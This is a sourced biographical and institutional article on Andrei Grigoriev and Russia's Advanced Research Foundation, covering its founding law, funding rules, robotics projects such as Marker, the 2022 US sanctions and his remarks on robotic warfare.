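# Andrei Grigoriev, director general of Russia's Advanced Research Foundation: career, record and public statements

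## The Advanced Research Foundation and the post of director general

Andrei Ivanovich Grigoriev is a retired Russian lieutenant general who has headed the Advanced Research Foundation (FPI, from the Russian *Fond perspektivnykh issledovaniy*) since early 2013. President Vladimir Putin appointed him at the end of January that year, about three and a half months after signing the law that created the foundation.

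The FPI is a state fund that finances defence research with a high risk of failure. English-language sources translate its name in several ways, including Foundation for Advanced Research, Future Research Fund and Advanced Research Foundation (ARF). Journalists often call it "the Russian DARPA", after the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funded early work on the internet and stealth aircraft.

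### Why Russia created the foundation

Adamsky (2014), in *Defense Innovation in Russia*, traces the plan to September 2010. Dmitry Medvedev, then president, told a meeting on the arms industry that Russia needed a body to find and order risky breakthrough technologies, and gave DARPA as the example. Medvedev thought upgrading Soviet designs was not enough. Andrei Kokoshin had promoted similar ideas in the early 1990s, but with no lasting result.

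Dmitry Rogozin, the deputy prime minister in charge of the defence industry, turned the idea into a bill. According to Altair's *FR tworzy fundusz badań obronnych* (2012), by April 2012 he had told a Russian defence magazine that the Military-Industrial Commission, the government body that coordinates arms production and procurement, had finished the draft. Putin sent the bill to parliament in June, and the State Duma, the lower house, passed it at first reading in July.

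Rogozin told the deputies that the foundation's sole purpose was to close a gap with the West in advanced research after 20 years of stagnation in Russian military science and the defence industry. Elsewhere, Adamsky notes, he put Russia's lag in core defence technologies at "decades". Rogozin also wanted military orders to pull the rest of Russian industry along, as he believed they had in the 1930s, and to make the country less dependent on oil and gas.

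Russia already had many defence institutes, but Adamsky explains that they were busy with current orders and had no time for distant or doubtful ideas. In *Фонд перспективных исследований в системе оборонных инноваций* ("The Advanced Research Foundation in the defence innovation system"), a report for the Military-Industrial Commission's public council, Klabukov, Kramnik and Lebedev (2013) argued that money was no longer the main obstacle. They wrote that no ministry could set a technical goal, coordinate the others and follow the work through to a result, and that no existing fund supported the stage between a single laboratory device and a technology that a factory can reproduce. They thank Grigoriev for his help with the report, so he at least knew of their argument in his first year, though their recommendations were not binding.

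The Duma passed the bill at its third reading on 28 September 2012, and the Federation Council, the upper house, approved it on 10 October. Putin signed it on 16 October, as Russian Aviation's *Vladimir Putin signed the law on establishing the Foundation for Perspective Studies* (2012) and RIA Novosti's *Putin Signs 'DARPA' Future Research Fund Bill* (2012) reported. It became Federal Law No. 174-FZ. The foundation was registered on 21 December, according to the legal news service JD Supra (2013), more than a month before it had a head.

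### What the law requires of it

By law, the foundation promotes high-risk research for defence and state security that might bring "qualitatively new results", in the English wording of spbtech.ru's *Foundation for Advanced Research (FPI)*. This research covers military technology, technology in general and the "socio-economic" sphere. It includes dual-use products, which have both military and civilian uses.

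A summary from Siberian Federal University, Сибирский федеральный университет's *Принят закон о Фонде перспективных исследований* (2012), sets out four main functions:

- to form a scientific view of threats critical to defence and security, their causes and the ways to remove them;
- to decide the main directions of high-risk research;
- to seek out, commission, test and support new ideas and designs;
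- to bring those ideas to the level of projects with a theoretical or experimental case for putting the results to use.

The last function also marks the limit of the foundation's duty, which is to show that something can work and is worth having. Others are responsible for production. Grigoriev described the job in the same way soon after his appointment. By Adamsky's account, he expected the FPI to look 15 to 20 years ahead and to build only demonstrators, working models that prove an idea feasible before anyone decides to manufacture it.

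### The director general and the two boards

The FPI has a supervisory board of trustees, a management board and a director general. According to JD Supra, which translates the name of the board of trustees as "Board of Guardians", its 15 members are seven representatives of the government, seven of the president, and the director general. Reports from January 2013 say Putin named only 14 trustees because the last seat was reserved for the director general, who had not yet been appointed.

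According to TASS, the trustees nominate the director general and the president appoints him, while the trustees choose the foundation's other senior managers themselves. The director general also has a vote on the board that oversees his work.

Rogozin was the first chair of the board of trustees. The director general, a different person, runs the staff and chairs the management board. English-language accounts blur the distinction. Adamsky describes Rogozin as chairing the FPI, and a Moscow Times article of January 2014 calls Grigoriev the FPI's "head of research". In October 2012, even RIA Novosti could not say whether Rogozin would become director himself.

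Neither the university's summary of the law nor JD Supra's gives the director general's term of office, the grounds for dismissal or a list of the post's powers. JD Supra describes the law as a general framework that government decisions and the trustees' internal rules will fill in. The foundation's funding rules are better evidence of what the director general's own board can decide.

### From proposal to handover

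The Advanced Research Foundation's presentation *О Фонде перспективных исследований* ("About the Advanced Research Foundation"), which is undated but has figures up to 2023, gives the fullest account of those rules. Under them, every project must start from a defence or security need, even if it may later find civilian buyers.

Competition for the foundation's support was stiff, at least early on. By January 2014 companies and members of the public had submitted about 1,000 proposals and the foundation was developing 12 main projects, according to The Moscow Times' *Weapons Research Agency Strives To Rival U.S. Counterpart*. Successful applicants can expect a contract two to six months after applying, depending on the kind of support.

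The foundation offers four kinds of support: a preliminary project, a "targeted search laboratory", a full project, and help with putting a result into use. The full project is the largest, at up to 2 billion roubles over two to three years, usually with industrial partners. Its backers defend it before the foundation's scientific and technical council, a panel of experts. A laboratory appears to get up to 30 million roubles a year for at most three years, and its case goes to the trustees. The other two kinds last no more than a year. One can receive up to 15 million roubles and is heard by the expert council, while the other can receive up to 3 million and is heard by the management board. On paper, the board that Grigoriev chairs hears only the smallest requests. The funding table doesn't show how far he steers the larger ones before they reach the experts or the trustees.

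The foundation measures progress by technology readiness levels, a scale on which level 1 is a basic principle and level 9 is a system proven in use. Early support takes an idea from level 2, a concept on paper, to level 3, an experiment showing that the concept is feasible. A full project goes from level 3 to level 6, a prototype that works in realistic conditions.

The FPI does much of its work in laboratories that it sets up and directs. In early 2013 Rogozin said that universities would supply the people, who would work in groups for three to five years on whether an idea was feasible (Medetsky, *Military Research Agency Chief Appointed*). Under the rules in the FPI's presentation, the laboratories recruit by competition, mostly among young specialists. Salaries follow the highest of the averages for the host enterprise, the category of worker, the industry and the region, with bonuses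 of 30 per cent for good work and 10 per cent for producing intellectual property. Overheads may not exceed 10 per cent, and the price of a laboratory's work includes no profit. Special equipment and subcontractors each need a separate decision. These terms are meant to attract scientists, and a host institute gains little from them beyond the equipment and the staff.

When a project ends, the foundation has a team, a technology and a demonstrator to pass on. The state owns the intellectual property. The FPI hands over results for defence and other state needs free of charge to the Defence Ministry, the Ministry of Industry and Trade, or state corporations. For dual-use technology, it can sell licences, sell the rights outright, or contribute them to a company's capital. Sometimes the team also moves to a defence enterprise or a new firm built around the laboratory.

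The foundation counts 878 pieces of intellectual property from 2013 to 2023. Of these, 253 went to federal bodies and state corporations, and 514 were licensed to other organisations. The FPI used 81 in its own projects before those projects had finished, and the remaining 30 were still being transferred to users. These figures account for every item, but they don't show how many projects succeeded in a field where failure is expected to be common. The foundation counts patents, programs and pieces of know-how rather than projects, and a failed project can still produce several. Its definition of a "realised" project result is also generous. Use in a planning document, in another ministry's research or in a further FPI project is enough, even if no soldier ever handles the product.

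Klabukov and colleagues saw the handover as the weak point from the start. They wanted the FPI to remain each project's guardian through state trials and until the armed forces adopted it, even after the FPI had stopped funding it. Otherwise, they warned, gaps in the Russian system would keep even the FPI's most successful work from producing strategic results.

### The comparison with DARPA

Judging by the figures below, the FPI is less like DARPA than its nickname suggests. The DARPA figures are mostly from Klabukov and colleagues, who used data for 2010, and the FPI figures are from TASS and The Moscow Times.

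| | FPI | DARPA |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Non-profit state fund with its own federal law | Agency inside the US Defense Department |
| Customers | Armed forces, Interior Ministry, Federal Security Service (FSB) | Defense Department and the armed services |
| Staff | Up to 100 planned; 30 in January 2014 | 257, of whom 87 were programme managers |
| Annual budget | 3.3 billion roubles (about $100 million) in 2014 | About $3 billion |
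| Work under way | 12 main projects in January 2014 | 1,898 contracts in 120 programmes |

Reports of the FPI's early budgets conflict. Medetsky reported 150 million roubles for 2013, when the foundation was still looking for an office, and said Rogozin expected the sum to grow to at least 3 billion a year. The 150 million was probably start-up money, and the budget grew faster than Rogozin's forecast implies. The Moscow Times later gave 2.3 billion for 2013 and 3.3 billion for 2014. But in RIA Novosti's *Russian Military Research Agency to Get $100M in 2014* (2014), the foundation's spokesman called the same 3.3 billion a cut of 12.5 per cent, which would put the 2013 budget at nearly 3.8 billion. The two reports agree on 2014, though they rely on the same spokesman. The foundation's own presentation gives ceilings for single projects but no annual total, so the comparison has to rest on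 the 2014 figure.

That figure rules out some much higher estimates. Adamsky found Russian sources that put the FPI's budget at $3 billion to $12 billion a year, which would have matched or far exceeded DARPA's, and others that gave the same numbers, correctly, in roubles. The foundation's budget was about 0.2 per cent of the 1.5 trillion roubles that Russia planned to spend on its military in 2014. Klabukov and colleagues put DARPA's share of US defence spending at 0.7 per cent, while another estimate that Adamsky cites puts it at 0.45 per cent.

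The foundation's place in government is a more interesting difference. Rogozin wanted the foundation to answer to the whole government, because the police and the security service needed breakthroughs as well as the army. Adamsky reports that Russian commentators worried that a body outside the Defence Ministry would lack the influence to get its results adopted. The ministry was meanwhile building its own department for breakthrough technologies, and the division of labour between the two was unclear. Klabukov and colleagues saw some duplication as deliberate and compared the FPI to the special committees that ran the Soviet atomic and radar programmes outside the ordinary ministries. Those committees had very large powers and direct access to the country's leadership. The FPI, with 30 employees and a budget drawn from the state armaments programme, was much weaker, even though the president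 had appointed its director general.

DARPA also gives individuals more discretion than the FPI does. A DARPA programme manager, hired for three to five years, can settle the price of a contract, its legal form and who keeps the intellectual property. Applicants to the FPI go before a council or a board. Adamsky's complaint that the foundation had too many layers of managers and advisers from the beginning seems fair on this evidence, though a body that awards up to 2 billion roubles at a time has reasons to require more than one person's approval.

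Another critic, Igor Korotchenko, editor of the magazine *National Defense*, told The Moscow Times that Russia lacked specialists able to spot promising fields and that its planners looked only three to five years ahead. Putin wanted the foundation's projects to be ambitious but realistic, and in January 2014 he warned against "sand castles". That warning fits poorly with a law written to fund high-risk projects. The defence journalist Alexander Golts told Medetsky that secrecy would keep dual-use results from ever reaching civilian industry. The 514 licences are some evidence against his prediction, but the foundation does not break them down between civilian firms and arms makers.

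## Education, military career and appointment in 2013

Grigoriev spent much of his career before 2013 in the Defence Ministry and its research institutes. The public record of those years consists mainly of a rank, a seat on a government commission and one sentence that the US Treasury published in 2022.

### Name, date of birth and namesakes

The US sanctions list gives Grigoriev's date of birth as 30 January 1963, so he turned 50 within days of his appointment. The entry cites no source for the date. Lursoft, a Latvian data company, has a copy of the entry, *Andrey Ivanovich GRIGORYEV* (2022), which also lists his citizenship and a Russian taxpayer number, but no place of birth.

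It lists four spellings of the Russian name Андрей Григорьев: Andrey Grigoryev, Andrei Grigoryev, Andrey Grigoriev and Andrej Grigor'ev. The surname varies because English has no equivalent of the Russian soft sign (ь), which writers render as *y*, *i* or an apostrophe. The list omits Andrei Grigoriev, another common version. The Moscow Times and TASS prefer Andrei Grigoryev, so a search under a single spelling will miss part of the record. A search for his employer can also miss sources, since The Moscow Times (2013) called it the "Foundation for Advanced Military Research" in August of that year.

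Grigoriev is a common surname, and several other people turn up in the same searches:

- Anatoly Ivanovich Grigoriev (1943–2023) was a physiologist who worked on space medicine. He shares the general's surname, patronymic (the middle name formed from a father's first name) and initials. Russian scientists often sign papers with initials only, so a paper by "A. I. Grigoriev" may well be his. The State Prizes of 1989 and 2001 are his too.
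- Alexander Andreyevich Grigoryev (1949–2008) was a KGB and FSB officer who also held the title of director general, at the State Reserves Agency.
- Andrei Terentevich Grigorev was a Soviet major general of signal troops who died in July 1941, according to The Generals of WWII's *Grigorev, Andrei Terentevich*.
- Yuri Innokentyevich Grigoryev, a member of the State Duma, appears in OFAC's *Sanctions List Search* under the same US sanctions programme as the head of the FPI.
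- Sergey Grigorov, whose surname is slightly different, ran Russia's export control service. He joined the government's defence industry commission in September 2004, as reported in Interfax's *Russian General Staff Chief and FSTEC Director appointed members*. English-language reports later used almost the same name for the commission on which Andrei Grigoriev sat.

The full name with the patronymic, Andrei Ivanovich, rules out all five. Initials don't.

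### Schooling and service

In June 2022, the U.S. Department of the Treasury imposed sanctions on the FPI and Grigoriev, its director general. The department's *U.S. Treasury Sanctions Nearly 100 Targets in Putin's War Machine* (2022) states that he studied at technical, military and scientific institutes in Russia, served in the Defence Ministry's research institutions and held leadership positions in the ministry. It does not name the institutes or posts, or give any degree, field of research or dates.

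Grigoriev was born in 1963, so he would normally have left school at the start of the 1980s and finished a first degree around the middle of the decade. If he did, he studied in the Soviet Union and may have first served under the Soviet Defence Ministry rather than the Russian one that the Treasury mentions. The reference to "scientific" institutes may mean that he did postgraduate research, since Russian research institutes train people for higher degrees. But the Treasury doesn't mention a doctorate or any other qualification, and neither do Medetsky, TASS or The Moscow Times in their reports of his appointment.

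Medetsky called Grigoriev a retired lieutenant general, which in the Russian forces is the second-lowest of four general's ranks, one above major general. He had therefore reached that rank and left active service by about the age of 50. None of these accounts includes the dates of his promotion or retirement. It is also unclear whether he was still on active service when he joined the Military-Industrial Commission, his last known post before the FPI.

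Sources disagree about Grigoriev's rank on the commission. *Дайджест инноваций и высоких технологий* (2013) ("Digest of innovation and high technology"), a press digest from Moscow's Higher School of Economics, reprints an item from the news site Vzglyad that calls him the commission's first deputy head. The same item quotes Ivan Kharchenko, who held that position and described Grigoriev simply as a member. Vzglyad seems to have confused the two men, since Kharchenko was in a position to know and The Moscow Times' *Defense Industry Plans 'Crisis' Shopping Abroad* also describes Grigoriev as an ordinary member. Neither account gives the date he joined or describes his work on the commission.

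| Particular | What is on record | Source | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth | 30 January 1963 | Lursoft, copying the US list | Place |
| Education | Technical, military and scientific institutes | U.S. Department of the Treasury | Names, subjects, degrees, years |
| Research service | Defence Ministry research institutions | U.S. Department of the Treasury | Names, field, years |
| Ministry posts | "Leadership positions" | U.S. Department of the Treasury | Titles, departments, years |
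| Rank | Lieutenant general, retired | Medetsky | Dates of promotion and retirement |
| Commission | Member in January 2013 | The Moscow Times; Higher School of Economics | Date of joining, duties |

### The search for a head and the appointment

After Putin signed the law in October 2012, the foundation still needed a director general, and Rogozin later described finding one as the hardest part of the work. The Russian defence industry was short of managers. In January 2013 Givi Dzhandzhgava, deputy head of a firm that makes aircraft navigation equipment, told The Moscow Times that the industry's biggest problems included a lack of qualified staff and an absence of professional managers.

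The decision took less than two weeks. Rogozin held the first meeting of the board of trustees on 21 January. According to the Higher School of Economics' digest, he had written on a social network beforehand that he hoped the meeting would deal with personnel. On 24 January he announced on Facebook that Putin had appointed the trustees. Interfax's *Rogozin says he became head of supervisory board* reported his forecast that a director general would be appointed "within the next few days".

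Kharchenko publicly named Grigoriev as the nominee the same day, while speaking to several hundred lobbyists and officials, mostly about how Russia could buy Western technology cheaply during the economic crisis. Kharchenko hoped that Putin would soon issue the decree so that building up the foundation could start properly.

It is not entirely clear who chose Grigoriev. The trustees were responsible for nominating a candidate, but Vzglyad reported that the Military-Industrial Commission had proposed him to the president, and Kharchenko's words do not settle the question. The difference matters little in practice, because Rogozin chaired both bodies. Grigoriev was a member of the commission, and the reports of that week mention no other candidate.

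Putin appointed Grigoriev in the last week of January 2013. The Higher School of Economics' digest of the Russian press for 16–31 January includes his nomination but not his appointment, so the decree probably came very late in the month. An item in the digest dated 30 January still describes Rogozin as head of the foundation. The U.S. Department of the Treasury dates Grigoriev's leadership from February 2013, which fits an appointment at the end of January and a start a few days later.

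Grigoriev was therefore appointed in 2013, not in 2012 as is commonly stated. The trustees did not meet until 21 January 2013, and three days later Kharchenko was still calling Grigoriev a candidate. The mistake probably comes from confusing his appointment with the foundation's creation. For example, when The Moscow Times reported a radio interview with Grigoriev in August 2013, it correctly introduced him as head of the foundation and said the foundation was created in October 2012. A hurried reader could take that date for the start of his term.

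He spent his first half-year largely on planning. On 7 August Rogozin said that the foundation had an approved work plan for the next three years and would show Putin its first results in November, according to TASS's *Work plan for Advanced Research Foundation approved for next 3 yrs*.

### Rogozin's reasons and Golts's doubt

Rogozin told reporters that the director general needed "versatile technical knowledge", since the foundation would have to judge ideas from many fields. The director also had to be "a fireball who has a sense for the newest" and most interesting work, and for what had to be done. Rogozin said that Grigoriev had "some success to his name in the matter of creating weapons prototypes".

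If Rogozin described it fairly, that experience suited the job, because someone who has taken a weapon as far as a prototype knows what building a demonstrator involves. The technical, military and scientific schooling in the Treasury's biography also fits the demand for broad knowledge. But Rogozin did not name any of the weapons or explain whether Grigoriev had designed the prototypes, managed the designers or written the ministry's requirements, which all take different skills. The description of Grigoriev as a "fireball" is a judgement of temperament by the official who had presided over the selection.

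Alexander Golts, the defence journalist who also doubted the foundation's prospects, told Medetsky on the Monday after the appointment that he had heard nothing noteworthy about Grigoriev. Medetsky summed up the two reactions by writing that people had called Grigoriev both "a ball of fire and a complete unknown".

Both descriptions could be true. An officer who works on secret weapons usually can't publish his results or give interviews about them, so a reporter might hear nothing about him however able he was. Golts's remark is therefore weak evidence about Grigoriev's ability, but better evidence that he had no public reputation in the debate about reforming Russian defence research.

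Secrecy may not be the whole explanation. In the same fortnight, Russian newspapers could describe the careers of two other military men with new jobs in defence technology, the deputy defence ministers Oleg Ostapenko and Yuri Borisov. According to the Higher School of Economics' digest of the reports, Ostapenko had commanded units of the Strategic Rocket Forces, the Plesetsk cosmodrome and then the Aerospace Defence Forces. Borisov had left the armed forces in 1998 after 20 years to run the government's radio-electronics directorate, and had later worked at the industry ministry and on the Military-Industrial Commission. These posts were public by nature, while Grigoriev's leadership positions in the ministry may have been less prominent or in departments that the ministry preferred not to discuss.

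Grigoriev's career mostly shows outsiders how the state regarded him. He was promoted many times to become a lieutenant general, and his seat on the commission meant that senior officials wanted him near decisions about weapons. Neither fact shows whether he could tell a promising idea from a bad one, which was the main skill the FPI needed in its head. Officers are also promoted for being reliable administrators, and when research is secret, outsiders have difficulty telling a good administrator from a gifted researcher.

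Grigoriev came from the kind of defence institute whose shortcomings had helped persuade Russia to set up the FPI. He might have brought the habits of such institutes with him, or understood their failings better than an outsider would. His years in the ministry gave him a clear advantage over a university scientist or a businessman, because he knew the organisation that would have to take over most of the foundation's military results.

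## The foundation's work under Grigoriev since 2013

The FPI grew quickly in Grigoriev's first three years. It had 12 main projects in January 2014. Two years later, Putin told a meeting that the trustees had approved "several dozen" projects and that seven were complete, according to Kremlin.ru's *Meeting on the Advanced Research Fund's development* (2016). He wanted the foundation's projects to become the basis of Russia's armaments in 2025–2030.

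Putin also warned that falling state revenue might force the government to set aside anything that was not an absolute priority. He said the urgent work was on soldiers' equipment, small arms and surveillance systems, and named robots as another priority. Vitaly Davydov, Grigoriev's deputy and head of the scientific and technical council, sounded less worried about money. He said in TASS's *No reduction in Advanced Research Foundation effectiveness expected despite funding cuts* that an expected 10 per cent cut would delay some projects without doing much harm.

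The foundation's count of intellectual property up to 2023 can't be used to update Putin's figures, and it includes no total for laboratories. The FPI opened its robotics centre, the National Center for the Development of Technology and Basic Elements of Robotics, in 2015, according to Army Recognition. It has also set up smaller laboratories inside existing institutes, including one at the Institute of Immunology.

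### The Marker ground robot

Marker is an unmanned ground vehicle that weighs about three tonnes and comes in tracked and wheeled versions. The FPI's robotics centre developed it with the Russian robotics company Android Technics. *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia* (Edmonds, Bendett et al., 2021) names five other contributors, including Southern Federal University and the aviation institute GosNIIAS.

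It is less clear who started the Marker project. The FPI calls it a joint project, while Android Technics lists it as its own "initiative development", a phrase Russian arms makers normally use for work begun without a state order. Both descriptions could be right if the company proposed the vehicle and the foundation then backed it.

In February 2021, Grigoriev told journalists that Marker would be used to test technologies for combat robots up to the fifth generation, rather than become a weapon itself (TASS, *Marker robotic platform to be updated for testing of future Russian military*, 2021). Even the second generation was still only a concept at the time. The Defence Ministry would develop the actual robots.

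His subordinates described the same limit on the foundation's role. In *Combat Robot "Marker" to be Completed in 2021* (New Defence Order. Strategy, 2020), Davydov said that the project should end in 2021 with a demonstrator made up of five vehicles, and that the FPI had no authority to decide whether the robot entered service. Oleg Martyanov, the head of the robotics centre, told Defence Blog that the robot would go to the Defence Ministry after its final tests that year.

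The trials began with two tracked vehicles. On 17 October 2019 the developers tested a module that launches a group of small reconnaissance drones from the vehicle, according to Janes (2019). In December 2020 the FPI reported that Marker had navigated fully autonomously in winter conditions. The control system plots a route and changes it when the vehicle meets trees, ravines or bushes, according to Defence Blog's *Russia unveils new modular unmanned ground vehicle*. In 2021 several Markers drove themselves through forested terrain to a destination the developers had chosen.

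A guard version of Marker spent 10 days at the Vostochny spaceport, where it patrolled the perimeter autonomously, identified buildings and other structures, and interacted with security staff. This account comes from Android Technics, as reported by Army Recognition, and most of the other test results also come from the FPI or the builder. The results are good evidence that Marker can drive itself, but weaker evidence of how often it fails.

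Recognising people is harder. Android Technics said that someone would have to enter every employee into a database and teach the guard robot to tell friend from foe before it could pick out intruders. That may be practical at a spaceport with a fixed staff, but nobody has a list of everyone who might appear on a battlefield.

Marker's combat version can carry a machine gun, grenade launchers, anti-tank missiles and attack drones. In a video that Edmonds and colleagues describe, a soldier points out targets to the robot with his own weapon, so a person still chooses the targets. Martyanov wanted to go further and have a group of five Markers share information and carry out a task far from any operator.

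Modern War Institute's *Bureaucrat's Gambit* (2023), by the analyst Samuel Bendett, sets out three ways in which the robot might work in combat:

- an operator drives it by remote control;
- it drives itself, but an operator makes the final choice of target and decides whether to fire;
- it selects targets itself, and an operator has the final say.

Bendett could not tell which of them the Russians meant to test in Ukraine. The trials in Russia are closest to the second, since they showed autonomous driving but no independent decision to fire.

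Marker reached Ukraine through Rogozin, the foundation's early champion. By early 2023 he had lost his job as head of the space agency Roscosmos and was leading a group of military advisers called the Tsar Wolves. On 2 February he announced on Telegram that the "first four Marker robots" had arrived in the Donbas, though his video showed two (Ukrainska Pravda, *Former head of Russian Space Corporation sends Russian combat "robots" to Donbas*, 2023). If the foundation had built only the five Markers it planned, four would have been nearly the whole fleet.

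Rogozin presented the robots as an answer to American Abrams and German Leopard tanks. But he also said that when the robots arrived, his team was only starting to install anti-tank weapons, load images of targets and work out how the robots would fight as a group.

Bendett thought the deployment owed more to Rogozin's connections and self-promotion than to any Defence Ministry plan for a combat test, and told Popular Science that it had "a significant PR element". He saw more promise in the reconnaissance version, which sends up a drone on a power cable. Rogozin claimed that the drone could see 15 to 20 kilometres from a height of 150 metres, and Russian troops had long complained of poor reconnaissance at about that distance. The cable also makes the drone harder to jam. Bendett doubted that the armed version would do well against tanks, and pointed out that soldiers might have to risk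 their lives to fetch a Marker that broke down at the front.

In late March Rogozin said that Marker would go into serial production as soon as the version with Kornet anti-tank missiles had passed its tests at a Russian proving ground. But on 16 May Yevgeny Dudorov, executive director of Android Technics, told TASS that specialists were still fine-tuning Marker's small arms, grenade launchers and missiles. Neither man mentioned an order from the Defence Ministry. On this evidence, Marker, which began as a demonstrator, had reached a trial near the front, but the armed forces had not adopted it.

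The war also produced competitors. European Security & Defence's *Russian UGV developments influenced by Ukraine War* (2024) found that many new Russian ground robots came from volunteers, start-ups and small firms with no official connection to the defence industry or the ministry. They build with commercial parts, test the robots quickly and discard those that don't work. Marker was more sophisticated than that approach requires, and the FPI had spent years on it. Its navigation software may still be useful in other vehicles, and its developers said they could scale up the technology for tanks of up to 50 tonnes.

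### FEDOR and Vityaz

The FPI and Android Technics also developed FEDOR, a humanoid robot. *Artificial Intelligence in Russia* (2020), a newsletter from the American research organisation CNA, lists the robot's intended uses: rescue work for the Emergencies Ministry, work in high radiation for the nuclear industry, and mine clearance and casualty assistance for the armed forces. A human shape can help in such places because people design doors, ladders and tools for human bodies.

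In August 2019 FEDOR made its best-known trip, to the International Space Station aboard an uncrewed Soyuz spacecraft. Such a flight can show that a robot survives a launch and works in weightlessness, but not that it can clear a minefield or carry a wounded soldier.

The robot still needed work on its software afterwards. In a news item that CNA's newsletter dates to April 2020, FPI offered young scientists the chance to become software developers for FEDOR. CNA describes the rescue, nuclear and military roles as "envisioned" and names no ministry or company using the robot. FEDOR was therefore a working demonstrator, but there is no evidence that it became a product.

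The underwater vehicle Vityaz came closer to doing its intended job. The FPI developed it with the Defence Ministry and the submarine designer Rubin Design Bureau for deep-water missions. On 8 May 2020 it descended to the bottom of the Mariana Trench, the deepest part of the ocean, and navigated there independently using onboard AI. Autonomy is useful at such depths because radio waves hardly penetrate seawater, which makes remote control difficult. The dive does not show that the navy adopted the vehicle.

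### Proposals for military AI

In March 2018 the FPI announced that it had prepared proposals on AI standards for the Defence Ministry. According to CNA, it wanted Russian work on AI to follow four lines:

- image recognition;
- speech recognition;
- control of autonomous systems;
- support for weapons throughout their service life, including maintenance and logistics.

The foundation's role was advisory, and CNA does not report whether the ministry accepted the proposals. They matched much of the FPI's own work. Marker's developers tested machine vision, voice commands and autonomous control on a single vehicle, and in 2019 the foundation announced that it would use AI to interpret images from space. The exceptions are maintenance and logistics, which are not the main focus of any project CNA highlights in its profile of the foundation. An army may be able to use AI soonest in these areas,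 because a wrong prediction about a worn engine part usually does less harm than a wrong choice of target.

### Golts's three objections

When Putin appointed Grigoriev, Golts said he feared that secrecy would keep dual-use results out of civilian industry. He also told Medetsky that Russia had no community of experts to help identify promising ideas, and that most Russian factories had equipment too outdated to make high-tech products.

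The FPI responded to the shortage of experts by creating some of the missing expertise itself. Vechnaya Molodost's *Immunologists in uniform* reports that the FPI's immunology laboratory was to carry out research and monitor likely breakthroughs in biomedicine. In 2016 Putin praised the foundation for developing a system to select new ideas. The Russian Science Foundation (2025), a state body that awards research grants, planned to work more closely with the FPI in 2025, which could give the FPI access to more specialists.

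None of this shows that the FPI chooses well. Judging that would require knowing what happened to the ideas it rejected as well as those it funded. Edmonds and colleagues found that Russia's commercial, industrial and defence sectors were short of technical experts, especially in AI, partly because trained people had left for better-paid jobs abroad. This supports Golts, although he was talking about people who can judge research, not technical experts in general.

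Golts seems to have overestimated the effect of secrecy. The FPI granted 514 licences and publicised Marker and FEDOR widely. Yet Putin twice told the 2016 meeting that the FPI's technologies should reach civilian industry wherever possible, which suggests that he wanted more of them to do so. Marker has guarded a spaceport, which is a use outside combat, but this was a trial, and the customer would still be part of the state. Finding civilian buyers may be a bigger problem than secrecy, at least for robots.

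His objection about factories is the hardest to test against the FPI's results, because the foundation doesn't take projects past the demonstrator stage. A team can assemble five Markers by hand without a modern production line, but making hundreds that way would be harder. In May 2023, the serial production Rogozin had promised had still not begun because the weapons tests were unfinished.

Electronics provides better evidence. In June 2022 the U.S. Department of the Treasury accused a network linked to the FSB of covertly buying American, Japanese and European components for the Russian defence industry. If the accusation is right, Russian factories could not supply everything that weapons makers needed. An FPI official told Электроника (2025), a Russian electronics journal, that the foundation supports high-risk research in microelectronics and has a role connected with an advisory council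 at the Ministry of Industry and Trade. Research and advice may help eventually, but they do not re-equip factories. Of Golts's three objections, this one has probably held up best, though the volunteers who build robots from commercial parts have bypassed the old factories.

### The US sanctions of 2022

The U.S. Department of the Treasury imposed sanctions on the FPI and Grigoriev on 28 June 2022, four months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It acted under Executive Order 14024, on the ground that both operated, or had operated, in the "defense and related materiel sector" of the Russian economy. The Treasury did not have to prove that either had broken a law or that any FPI project had reached the battlefield.

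The sanctions block any property of the foundation or Grigoriev that is in the United States or that Americans control. They also bar Americans from almost all dealings with either, or with any company in which blocked persons together own at least half. The ban on dealings probably matters more to a Russian state fund and a retired general than the asset freeze, since it closes off American suppliers and research partners.

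The Treasury also said that the FPI was working on projects, including AI tools for predicting behaviour, that were supported by the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. It added that the foundation had worked on projects for "likely end use" by an elite GRU psychological warfare unit, known for large-scale hacking and for influence operations abroad.

The Treasury gave these claims as background to the sanctions, not as their legal ground. It did not name the projects, date them or explain whose behaviour the tools were meant to predict, and the word "likely" leaves room for error. The general claim is plausible, because the FPI exists to serve defence and state security and the GRU belongs to the armed forces. But the public evidence cannot show whether the tools worked or whether the GRU ever used them. The Treasury did not accuse Grigoriev personally of working with the psychological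 warfare unit.

Four of the FPI's trustees were already under US sanctions, including Rogozin and Sergey Chemezov, the head of the state arms and technology group Rostec. Rogozin was therefore still a trustee less than eight months before he announced that Marker had arrived in the Donbas. This may help explain how he got a test vehicle the Defence Ministry had not ordered.

### Whether Grigoriev still holds the post

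Grigoriev was still running the foundation when he spoke about Marker in February 2021, and the Treasury described him as its director general in June 2022. By then he had been in office for more than nine years. If the post has a fixed term of a few years, Putin must have reappointed him at least once, but the date of any reappointment is not established.

The latest evidence is much weaker. Base, a website that compiles sanctions data, still labelled Grigoriev head of the Advanced Research Foundation, in Ukrainian, when it last confirmed his entry on 24 April 2026. Compilers of such lists often keep the job title a person had when sanctioned, so the label could be years out of date. Oddly, the entry also shows no match for him on the main US list, perhaps because his name has many spellings. The last firm evidence that he held the post therefore dates from June 2022, and his position in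 December 2026 is unconfirmed.

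## What Grigoriev has said about robots and artificial intelligence in war

Grigoriev has talked publicly about combat robots since at least 2015, mostly to the state news agencies RIA Novosti and TASS. His best-known remark is a July 2016 forecast that operators and machines will fight future wars in place of soldiers. He has said much less about artificial intelligence. No report of these interviews quotes him using the term, though he has mentioned self-steering machines with artificial vision.

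### The 2016 forecast

RIA Novosti interviewed Grigoriev on 6 July 2016, and the Russian state broadcaster RT covered the interview in English the same day in *War machine* (2016). He expected "a greater robotization" of war, with "operators and machines, not soldiers shooting at each other on the battlefield". He predicted that powerful robot units would fight on land, in the air, at sea, under water and in space as part of large "reconnaissance-strike systems", which link the sensors that find targets to the weapons that hit them. The soldier would "gradually turn into an operator" and leave the battlefield.

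RT's English is a translation, so single words are weak evidence of what Grigoriev meant. But it is clear enough that he expected a person to stay in the system, with a different job and farther from the fighting. RT gives no date for this change.

In the same interview, Grigoriev discussed new equipment for infantry. Work on Ratnik-2, a set of gear for the "soldier of the future", was still under way, and the FPI was already planning a later project called Legionnaire. This would give infantrymen new firearms, new communications and better protection from bullets and shrapnel. These plans suggest that he did not expect infantry to disappear soon. RT's opening claim that the days of conventional soldiers were numbered goes further than anything it quotes him as saying.

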